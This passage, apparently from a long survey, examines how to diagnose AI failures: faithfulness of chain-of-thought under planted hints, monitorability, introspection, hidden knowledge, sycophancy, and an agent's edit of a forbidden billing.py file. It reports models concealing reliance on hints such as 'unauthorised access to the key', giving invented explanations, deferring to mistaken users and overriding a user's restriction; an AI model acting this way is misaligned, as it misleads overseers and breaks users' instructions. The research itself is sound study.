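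In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Models switched 10,276 times in response to the five hints that consisted of text. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. Young checked these judgements with a second method, which searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to three other models.

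| What the hint said | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
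| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged 69.7% of the influential hints overall, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search gave very different results for hints that cite a professor's opinion. The search counts any mention of a professor, while Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Judging whether an explanation is faithful is therefore a kind of behavioural annotation, and has the same problems with definitions and agreement.

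The rates also depend on the wording of the hints. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of them in Young's experiment, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that Sonnet 4 applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some unacknowledged cases may also be due to chance. Young asked each question without a hint only once, so a model whose answers varied between runs could have switched to the hinted option without being influenced by the hint.

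Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, allowed for such accidents. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning.) For each of eleven models, they chose questions that the model could answer correctly by itself, and planted a wrong answer in the metadata. They then measured

Δ = how often the model silently gave the planted answer − how often it gave that answer with no hint

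Δ was above zero for all eleven models. It was only 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b, but 0.38 for GPT-5.5, one of the newest models tested. Newer models don't seem reliably better in this respect. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI's own tests suggested the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's. They also report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less of it in the more powerful ones.

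Annotators who see only the model's final reply have much less evidence to work with. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but models may omit the hint simply because they were asked for an answer rather than an account of how they reached it. Either way, the agent's failure to mention the restriction in its final report on billing.py is weak evidence that it had forgotten it.

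### Leaving something out

An explanation can omit a factor and still be accurate about the others. If the agent writes that it is editing billing.py because the tax lookup is slow, this may well be true, even if a trained habit of finishing tasks whatever the consequences also influenced the edit. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments often misclassify this kind of incompleteness as unfaithfulness. A model's computation involves too many small influences for any readable paragraph to list.

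Zaman and Srivastava tested whether three small models had used written reasoning that failed the hint test by leaving out the hint. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the models had been using it. Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments on the professor's side, and those arguments might then decide the answer.

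They also sampled many responses to the same question. If a model omits a hint only for brevity, it should mention the hint in some of the other samples. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference when the hints were in metadata or visual markers.

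The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent samples. An annotator usually has one transcript, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava make a good case that omission doesn't discredit the rest of an explanation, but someone looking for the cause of a failure may need the factor that the model left out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) accepts that hint tests can exaggerate the problem but argues that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

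### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

An explanation can also describe a process that did not take place. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for 36 + 59 and answered 95. When asked how it got there, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

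To see how the model had added 36 and 59 to get 95, the researchers built an attribution graph, which traces the features that contributed to a token. The graph contained two main routes from the numbers to the answer. One route estimated the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which led to a feature for sums near 92. The other route found only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the routes give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

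The researchers worked out what these features respond to by recording their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also made a graph for the conversation in which the model gave its explanation, and found that the same features helped produce the answer.

The researchers also tested the last-digit feature with an intervention, though on a different task. The feature was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which in effect meant adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

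The model's explanation was partly right. Adding 6 and 9 corresponds fairly well to the last-digit route, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1. The approximate route arguably does the same job as carrying, since it puts the answer in the nineties when the tens alone add up to 80. As with the Clock and the Pizza, whether the explanation is accurate depends partly on the level of description. At the level of individual steps, though, the model described a procedure that the researchers did not find.

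Lindsey and colleagues might have missed it, since they report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graph also explains why the model wrote "95", but not why it wrote that it had carried the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. This is plausible, and it would apply well beyond arithmetic. People have written many explanations of why they broke an instruction, and a model could imitate those too.

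### Working backwards from the answer

The same study includes a clearer case of invention. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model can't calculate that cosine on its own, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the attribution graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", the model became less likely to write 0.8.

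Someone without access to the model's activations could have caught this too. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's calculation changed to match, although the cosine of a number can't depend on what the user thinks it is. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model could work out, it kept to the correct calculation whatever the user suggested. Changing the input was enough to show that the explanation was false, but the graph was still useful because it showed how the model had arrived at 0.8.

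Training can affect whether a model admits to using a hint or invents another reason. Dhoot and colleagues tested released versions of OLMo-3 from several stages of its training. After training on example responses, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the metadata gave a different one, and openly deferred to it. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it was more likely to reinterpret the question until the hinted answer seemed to follow from its own reasoning. The share of followed hints that it concealed rose from 43% to 57%. An annotator comparing the two versions might report less deference and more reasoning errors, even though part of the change was in how the model described the same behaviour.

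### Reasons that come after the decision

A model may settle on its answer before it finishes writing out its reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations of two large models while they were still reasoning. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the answer long before a reader could tell from the text. On difficult science questions, the written reasoning seemed to contribute much more. Stopping the models once the probes were confident reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on the easy questions and up to 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

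*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, and that the reasoning after that step doesn't change the answer's probability. If the billing.py agent's sentence about the cache came after such a step, the agent would have edited the file even if it hadn't written that sentence.

Researchers can test this by altering the reasoning and seeing what the model does next. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added mistakes to a model's reasoning or paraphrased it. The models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. In the case of the forbidden file, an engineer could delete the sentence about the cache and replay the run several times. If the agent edits the file just as often, the sentence wasn't needed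 for the edit. It might still be accurate, since the model could read the restriction narrowly without writing that down.

### When the model has to write it down

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model could not have done the task without it. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a task needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) and supported it with experiments on Gemini models.

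Dhoot and colleagues extended the test to other developers' models, planting a calculation that led to the answer instead of the answer itself. One hint gave the answer as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, counting A as 0, B as 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hinted option is C. With these harder hints, GPT-5.5's Δ fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation. The largest Δ with the harder hints was 0.17, for a Qwen model given a different kind of calculation.

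Dhoot and colleagues point out that a model may ignore a hard hint because it can't decode it silently, or because having to reason about the hint openly makes it less willing to use it. They also found that models differ in what they can do without writing. On hints based on multiplying long numbers, having to answer immediately made a big difference to most models but hardly any to Opus 4.8. Models often wrote out their working even when they didn't need to. Dhoot and colleagues think training may have given them this habit, and warn that further training could remove it.

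The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded".

For a long agent run, the argument supports some parts of the reasoning much more than others. The agent had to combine timings, code and the results of two failed fixes to discover that a tax lookup was slowing down the page. It probably needed its written notes to do this, so an annotator can give them considerable weight. Deciding that a restriction doesn't apply takes far less computation, and overlooking the restriction takes none. Even with the harder hints, the written calculation showed how the model worked out the planted answer, but not why it trusted that answer over its own. Cause labels often depend on reasons like these, which the model has the least need to write down.

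### Asking the model afterwards

People's accounts of their own reasons can be unreliable as well. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which they had asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by finding a plausible cause, much as an observer would.

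A model can easily explain an earlier action because the transcript is in its input. It can read that the instruction was forty turns old, infer that it must have lost track of the instruction, and apologise. An explanation produced this way is equivalent to another annotator's label, and it adds nothing to the three labels the engineer already has.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's report about its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. It must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just output a word whose representation happens to be active.

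Lindsey tested Claude models by changing their activations and asking what they noticed. In one trial, he took the difference between a model's activations on text in capital letters and on ordinary text, and added it to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported an unexpected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the change. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey says that failure is still the norm, and that even successful reports may contain invented details.

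Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent whether it meant to edit a file. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and on the next turn the model said it had been an accident. When he also added a representation of bread to the model's activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. This also meant that by changing those activations, he could make the model claim an intention it had not had.

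In a long agent run, the earlier activations may no longer be available. If the harness has replaced turn forty with a summary before the user asks about an edit made in that turn, the model can draw only on the summary.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an injected change, and others that affect where it says the change occurred. Outside these artificial settings, the evidence for introspection is mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model had some extra information about itself. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better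 than they matched other models' probabilities.

Explanations can also be useful for prediction. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict what a model would do on a new input, with and without its explanation of an earlier decision. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. If an agent says it treats small edits as exempt from restrictions, an engineer should take that seriously as a prediction about its next run. The prediction could be right even if the agent reached its decision in some other way. Similarly, a model that says "I carried the 1" may have added the numbers differently, but its explanation still correctly predicts that it will get most sums right.

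Asking the model for its explanation more than once is an easy precaution. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can explain the same decision differently on different attempts. If the agent attributes the failure to its memory in half of its replies and to its reading of the instruction in the other half, neither explanation deserves much weight. Consistent replies only weakly support an explanation, because a model can repeat the same plausible guess every time.

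### Labels that rest on a quoted reason

A quotation from the model's reasoning can be evidence of what information the model had without being evidence of why it acted. The sentence about the cache refers to the user's restriction. If the agent wrote that sentence before deciding to edit the file, it had retrieved the restriction, so "lost context" is almost certainly wrong, even if the rest of the sentence is a rationalisation.

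The sentence is much weaker evidence for "misread intent". Take the engineer's earlier priors of 0.5 for A (not retrieved), 0.3 for B (read too narrowly) and 0.2 for C (outweighed by a default), and suppose the quoted sentence rules out A. Let r be the probability of seeing such a sentence under C divided by its probability under B. Then

P(B | sentence) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2r)

If a model following a default would rarely justify itself this way, and r is 0.1, the probability of B rises to 0.94. If it would write the same justification just as often, r is 1 and the probability rises only to 0.60, entirely because A is ruled out. An annotator who quotes the sentence as proof of a misreading assumes that r is small, but in the cosine example, the model wrote a convincing justification for an answer it had taken from the user.

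The engineer can test the stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. If the agent edited the file because it interpreted the instruction as allowing small changes, it should stop when the instruction is changed to "no edits of any size". If it makes the edit anyway and gives a new reason, a narrow reading of the original wording is a poor explanation. If it stops, the cause could still be B or C, just as it could be A or C when repeating the instruction worked.

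Labels such as "misread intent" and "ignored instruction", and labels that name a motive, are therefore the most vulnerable to false explanations when an annotator bases them on a reason the model gave. "Lost context" has a related weakness when the evidence for it is that the reasoning never mentions the instruction, because models in the hint experiments often used information without mentioning it. Symptom labels such as "edited a forbidden file" are much safer. That label depends on the instruction and the edit, so it would be just as accurate if the agent had given a false reason or none.

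## Wrong answers: missing knowledge, unused knowledge or deference to the user

Suppose a user tells a model that the Java Trench is probably in the Pacific and asks which ocean it is in. The model answers "the Pacific". The trench is in the Indian Ocean, and an annotator who checks an atlas will probably write "knowledge gap". The atlas shows that the answer is wrong, but the annotator is also claiming that the model didn't learn the trench's location in training.

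At least two other explanations fit this transcript. The model may have learned the fact and failed to use it, or it may have deferred to the user's suggestion. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Answers to the same question without the user's suggestion | Inside the model | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Wrong, or right only by luck | Nothing links the trench to the Indian Ocean more than to other oceans | Let the model look it up |
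| Unused knowledge | Right with some prompts and wrong with others | Activations favour the Indian Ocean, but the output doesn't | Change the prompt, or how the model's scores become an answer |
| Deference to the user | Right | The suggestion changes the processing, and undoing that change restores the right answer | Train the model to give unsupported opinions less weight |

A wrong answer can also have more than one of these causes, since a user's suggestion should change a model's answer more easily if the model has learned the fact only weakly.

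### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

The question about the trench comes from *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked three small models trivia questions, six times each. They classed a fact as unknown to the model if all six answers were wrong and as known if all six were right. They left out facts that got a mix of right and wrong answers.

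They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Mistral 7B had placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but it switched to the Pacific when the prompt asked for factual and precise answers. With prompts like this, the models got 4% to 12% of the known questions wrong. The request for precision may not have caused these errors, because these prompts also contained one worked example instead of three. When the prompt began with three questions that had false answers, the error rate on known questions rose to between 11% and 24%.

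Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors on unknown ones. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of error need different fixes. That seems right, but the result follows partly from their definitions, because they counted a fact as known only if some prompt had already produced it.

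The two kinds of error were harder to separate inside the models. A classifier used activations to sort answers into correct ones, errors on known facts and errors on unknown facts. It was right about half the time with the milder prompts and 60% to 70% of the time after the false examples. Guessing would be right a third of the time in either case. An annotator also could not identify the kind of error from the question alone, because models that knew the same facts often got different ones wrong. Of the shared known facts that either of two models missed, only 10% to 36% were missed by both.

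In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues looked for unused knowledge more directly by training probes on activations at the tokens where a model states its answer. They reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. Six wrong answers in a row may therefore be poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues described questions for which a probe could identify the right answer although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

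### A false sense of recognition

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and found part of an explanation for why a model that lacks a fact guesses instead of saying so. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

Their attribution graphs suggested that the model declines to answer by default, because some features that promote refusal are active whenever a user asks the assistant a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal features and let the model answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model said that he played chess.

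This circuit can also misfire without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he had not written. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model couldn't recall one of his papers. Suppressing the "known answer" features made the model more likely to reply that it did not know.

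"Knowledge gap" is a fair label for the model's missing knowledge of Karpathy's papers, but it doesn't explain why the model answered anyway. Teaching the model Karpathy's publications would fix this answer, while a better check on whether it can recall the requested fact might prevent many other wrong answers. The evidence comes from a few prompts to one model, though *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) credits separate work by Ferrando and colleagues with linking false answers to a similar mechanism. A model that has often seen the words "Java Trench" might likewise name an ocean confidently without having learned which ocean the trench is in.

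### Clinical hazards that a probe could detect

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for unused knowledge in the model Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave it 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action, such as a harmful drug interaction. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign. A program searched the model's replies for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor", and counted 65 of the hazardous cases (45.1%) as detected.

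A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would give 50%. Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

If a reply reassured a patient who was taking two incompatible drugs, an annotator might well write "did not know about the interaction". On Basu and colleagues' interpretation, that label would usually be wrong, because the model had the information and failed to act on it. They tried four kinds of intervention to make models act on such information. One kind used a second model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that researchers can adjust. For each kind, the table shows the version with the most reported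 corrections.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard-related concepts near the top of their range in detected hazards (Steerling-8B) | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Setting 20 hazard-related features to their usual level in detected hazards (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing layer 22 towards its average state in detected hazards (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
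| Doing the same at layer 23, with a stronger push (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling-8B, switching off hazard-related concepts was not detectably better than switching off random ones. Switching off 20 hazard-related concepts corrected 17 missed hazards and lost 25 correct detections, while switching off 20 random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. Changing the features in the second row had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but poorly chosen features could also explain the result, and the researchers had derived these features from only the 400 cases.

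The last two interventions are nearly the same operation on neighbouring layers. Both helped only at high strength, and even the better one left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The comparison leaves out the benign cases, so it doesn't show whether higher strength caused false alarms.

The 53-point figure greatly overstates the gap because it subtracts a detection rate, which depends on how readily the model raises an alarm, from an AUROC, which does not. The probe's accuracy was 96% and the replies' was 70%. The program that read the replies also missed third-person advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version put the detection rate at 72.9%, so about half of the supposed misses were labelling errors. The researchers had used the original labels to choose which way to push the activations, so they may partly have been pushing the model towards different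 wording.

The probe's success may not have required much medical knowledge either. A physician had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that used only the source of each case would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe already scored 96% at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, so vocabulary and style could account for much of its success.

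Even a probe without these problems would not show whether the model uses the information. The physicians' judgements determined which patterns the probe detects, and the model's later layers may not respond to those patterns. That could explain why the interventions failed, but they could also have failed because the model uses the information in a form they did not change.

Basu and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt the label "did not know", but they don't establish that the model did know. They suggest using the probe separately to flag doubtful cases for a person to review. This could work even if the model doesn't use the information, provided the probe also performs well on cases from a single source.

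### The model that always answered yes

Some knowledge that seems hidden is available without looking inside the model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, September 2026) tested a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 1,200 logic problems. Each problem asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the researchers had made the other half invalid by changing one element of their meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

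An annotator would reasonably conclude that the model couldn't do the task. But a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for types of argument that it had not seen in training. Villuri and colleagues then looked at the scores the model gave to its two possible answers. The model says YES if

score(YES) − score(NO) > τ

where τ is normally 0. The difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it was above zero for all 1,200 problems. Suppose it is 3.8 for a valid conclusion and 2.1 for an invalid one. The model says YES to both, although its scores rank them correctly.

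Villuri and colleagues corrected this by changing only the cut-off, τ. They chose τ using 29 of the 30 types of argument, tested it on the remaining type, and repeated this for every type. With τ at about 2.93, accuracy rose to 81.0%. Setting τ to the median difference, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, worked equally well. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, mostly by shifting the differences to centre them on zero.

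The probe classified 89.8% of the problems correctly, still more than the corrected scores did. That advantage almost disappeared in versions of the model with 4 and 8 billion parameters. However, 113 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. An annotator who counted these as reasoning errors would have thought this model worse at logic than the 4-billion-parameter one, even though its scores gave the right answer 94.2% of the time.

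Two further tests show where changing the cut-off doesn't help. In one, the smallest model had to determine where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. It again answered YES every time, but on the longer paths neither its scores nor a probe did much better than chance, so there was little sign that it had computed the position. In the other, the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. With one ordering of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's scores almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. The model could evidently distinguish the two, but it had matched the letters to the wrong verdicts.

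Villuri and colleagues argue that a claim of hidden knowledge should include a comparison with the model's output scores. Basu and colleagues did not make this comparison for a simple yes-or-no answer, so a badly placed cut-off may account for part of the gap they found too. Visible text can also be as informative as a probe. When models had to write their own conclusions, ten features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted whether it was correct at least as well as the probes did.

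These are small models and artificial problems, and more knowledge may be hidden when a model has to recall a fact. According to Villuri and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues found a relative gap of 40% between the factual knowledge measured from hidden states and from output probabilities. For the Java Trench, an engineer could start by comparing the model's scores for "Indian" and "Pacific". If the right answer scores almost as high as the wrong one, "knowledge gap" is probably the wrong label. If it scores much lower, the fact may be missing or harder to retrieve.

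### Agreeing with the user's mistake

Researchers call excessive agreement with a user sycophancy. To distinguish it from ignorance, they often choose questions that a model answers correctly, then ask them again with a user's mistaken opinion added. If the model switches to the user's answer, it did not simply lack the fact. It may have detected the mistake and agreed anyway, or the opinion may have changed which answer it reached.

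*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions that came with a user's stated belief in a randomly chosen wrong option. On average, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time. The paper also examined Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into answer scores as if they came from the last layer. The right answer scored highest in the later layers when the prompt included no user opinion, but when it did, the user's answer began to score highest at around layer 19.

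Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge. But they report that the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer when the user had given an opinion, so the logit lens shows no earlier decision for the opinion to override. They reduced or induced sycophancy by copying activations between runs with and without the opinion. In Llama, however, they did this at the last layer, which is close to copying the answer itself.

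*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the case that models can detect a user's mistake and still agree with it. In twelve open-weight models, Pandey identified the attention heads whose output differed most between wrong and right user opinions, and those whose output differed most between true and false statements that no user had endorsed. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

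This is good evidence that the heads help Gemma-2-2B resist mistaken users, but weaker evidence that the model registers the mistake when it agrees with them. Pandey identified the heads from averages over many prompts, and Gemma-2-2B resisted the user in most cases. The heads might respond to the mistake only when the model resists.

Pandey also compared two versions of Llama 70B that differ only in their later training. The older version agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time and the newer one 3.5%, but most of the shared heads remained. A steep fall in sycophantic answers therefore doesn't imply that a model has learned more facts, or that training has rebuilt the part that responds to falsehoods.

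Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, object that Pandey's heads probably reflect whether a claim is true rather than what the user believes. They looked for the opinion itself, using only questions that a model answered correctly without the user's opinion and wrongly with it. They compared three prompts: the plain question, the question with the user's opinion added, and the question with the letters of two options swapped, which changed the correct letter without adding an opinion.

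They copied the activations at the final token from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. If d is the model's score for its original letter minus its score for the new letter, the effect of copying is

(d after copying − d before copying) / (d in the plain run − d before copying)

A value of 0 means copying had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, when only the letters had changed, copying had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. When the user had given an opinion, copying began to work at around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the final token before the model retrieved an answer, and it steered the retrieval towards the user's option.

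Some early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Probes on these heads could recover the user's answer but little about the right answer. Silencing a few of them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama with little loss of accuracy, but in the two other models the opinion was spread over more heads. Mostly the same heads carried the opinion when the user described an answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

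In Chen and colleagues' account, the user's opinion influences which answer the model retrieves, whereas "override" suggests that the model reaches the right answer and then discards it. Pandey could still be right that other heads respond to the mistake, if their signal is too weak to change the outcome. Chen and colleagues studied only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may work differently. If their account explains the Java Trench answer, the model had learned the fact, but the user's suggestion kept the model from retrieving it. "Unused knowledge" and "deference to the user" would then both be accurate.

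### Different kinds of sycophancy

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models treat a user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight, so deference might have little to do with pleasing the user. They took questions that four recent commercial models had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. Experts, reference works and search tools swayed the models far more often than users did. A user's opinion had only slightly more influence than the same opinion from an unidentified third party.

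Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. They tested older, smaller models, and a user who claims to be a professor is a weaker source than a textbook, so the results may not conflict.

Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only a private grader would see their answers. The user's opinion influenced the answers about as much as before, which counts against the idea that the models were seeking approval at that moment. But training on human approval could have made them tend to agree with the user even when the user won't see the answer.

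Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers from each of two open models with billions of weights. Both models became less sycophantic, but also less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and acceptance of reliable information seem to share some of their mechanisms.

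The commercial models showed a similar trade-off. On a mix of questions they had answered correctly and incorrectly, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. For suggestions from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. An annotator who counted only sycophantic answers would miss how rarely Opus 5 accepted good corrections.

Other behaviour that annotators might call sycophantic seems to work differently. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise. For each behaviour, they calculated the average difference between the model's activations with and without it, then added this difference to the activations or subtracted it while the model ran. They could change how often the model praised the user with little effect on how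 often it agreed, and could change how often it agreed with little effect on praise.

Vennemeyer and colleagues could also change the model's agreement with false claims separately from its agreement with true ones, although the two look the same in the output when the model repeats the user's answer. The activations for the two kinds of agreement were almost indistinguishable in early layers and clearly different in later ones. The later difference may partly reflect how the model represents whether a claim is true, since the claims are false in one case and true in the other. They conclude that "shared behavioral labels do not imply shared mechanisms".

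The heads involved also depend on how the user applies pressure. Chen and colleagues found that just four of the ten most important early heads were the same when the user only asked "Are you sure?" as when the user named an answer. Several of the others carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the weights behind factual sycophancy also contribute to overly positive feedback or excessive validation of a user's moral views.

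Probes alone may not be enough to establish these distinctions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Genadi and colleagues could detect sycophancy with probes on activations but had limited success using the results to change it.

A codebook with a single "sycophancy" label would combine failures that may need different repairs. An annotator can see from the transcript whether the user named a wrong answer, expressed doubt without naming one, or asked for an opinion on their own work. The annotator could give each situation its own symptom label without guessing at the mechanism. For the first two, an engineer could then rerun the question without the user's remark to see whether the answer changes.

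## Forgotten context, misread intent and ignored instructions

The three labels for the edit to billing.py ("lost context", "misread intent" and "ignored instruction") leave four possible causes. The harness could have cut or reworded the restriction before it reached the model, or the model could have failed to retrieve it, read it too narrowly, or given more weight to a default.

An engineer should check these possibilities in that order, because reading a log can often settle the first and the others require experiments.

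### What the model received

An ordinary transcript shows the user's restriction near the top, even if it was no longer in the model's input by turn 40. A full log also records the exact text that the harness sent to the model on each turn, so the engineer can search the input for turn 40. If the restriction is missing, the model couldn't have misread or ignored it on that turn. But the agent may have misread it earlier, while it was still in the input, so the engineer should also check turn 23, when the agent may have put "optimise billing.py" on its to-do list.

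The codebook in *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) classes a failure as "incomplete" if the information needed for an action never entered the agent's context, and "overlooked" if the information was there but the action contradicted it. *ACCORD* applies these labels to 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks: AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and shopping, and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores.

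| Benchmark | Incomplete | Overlooked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
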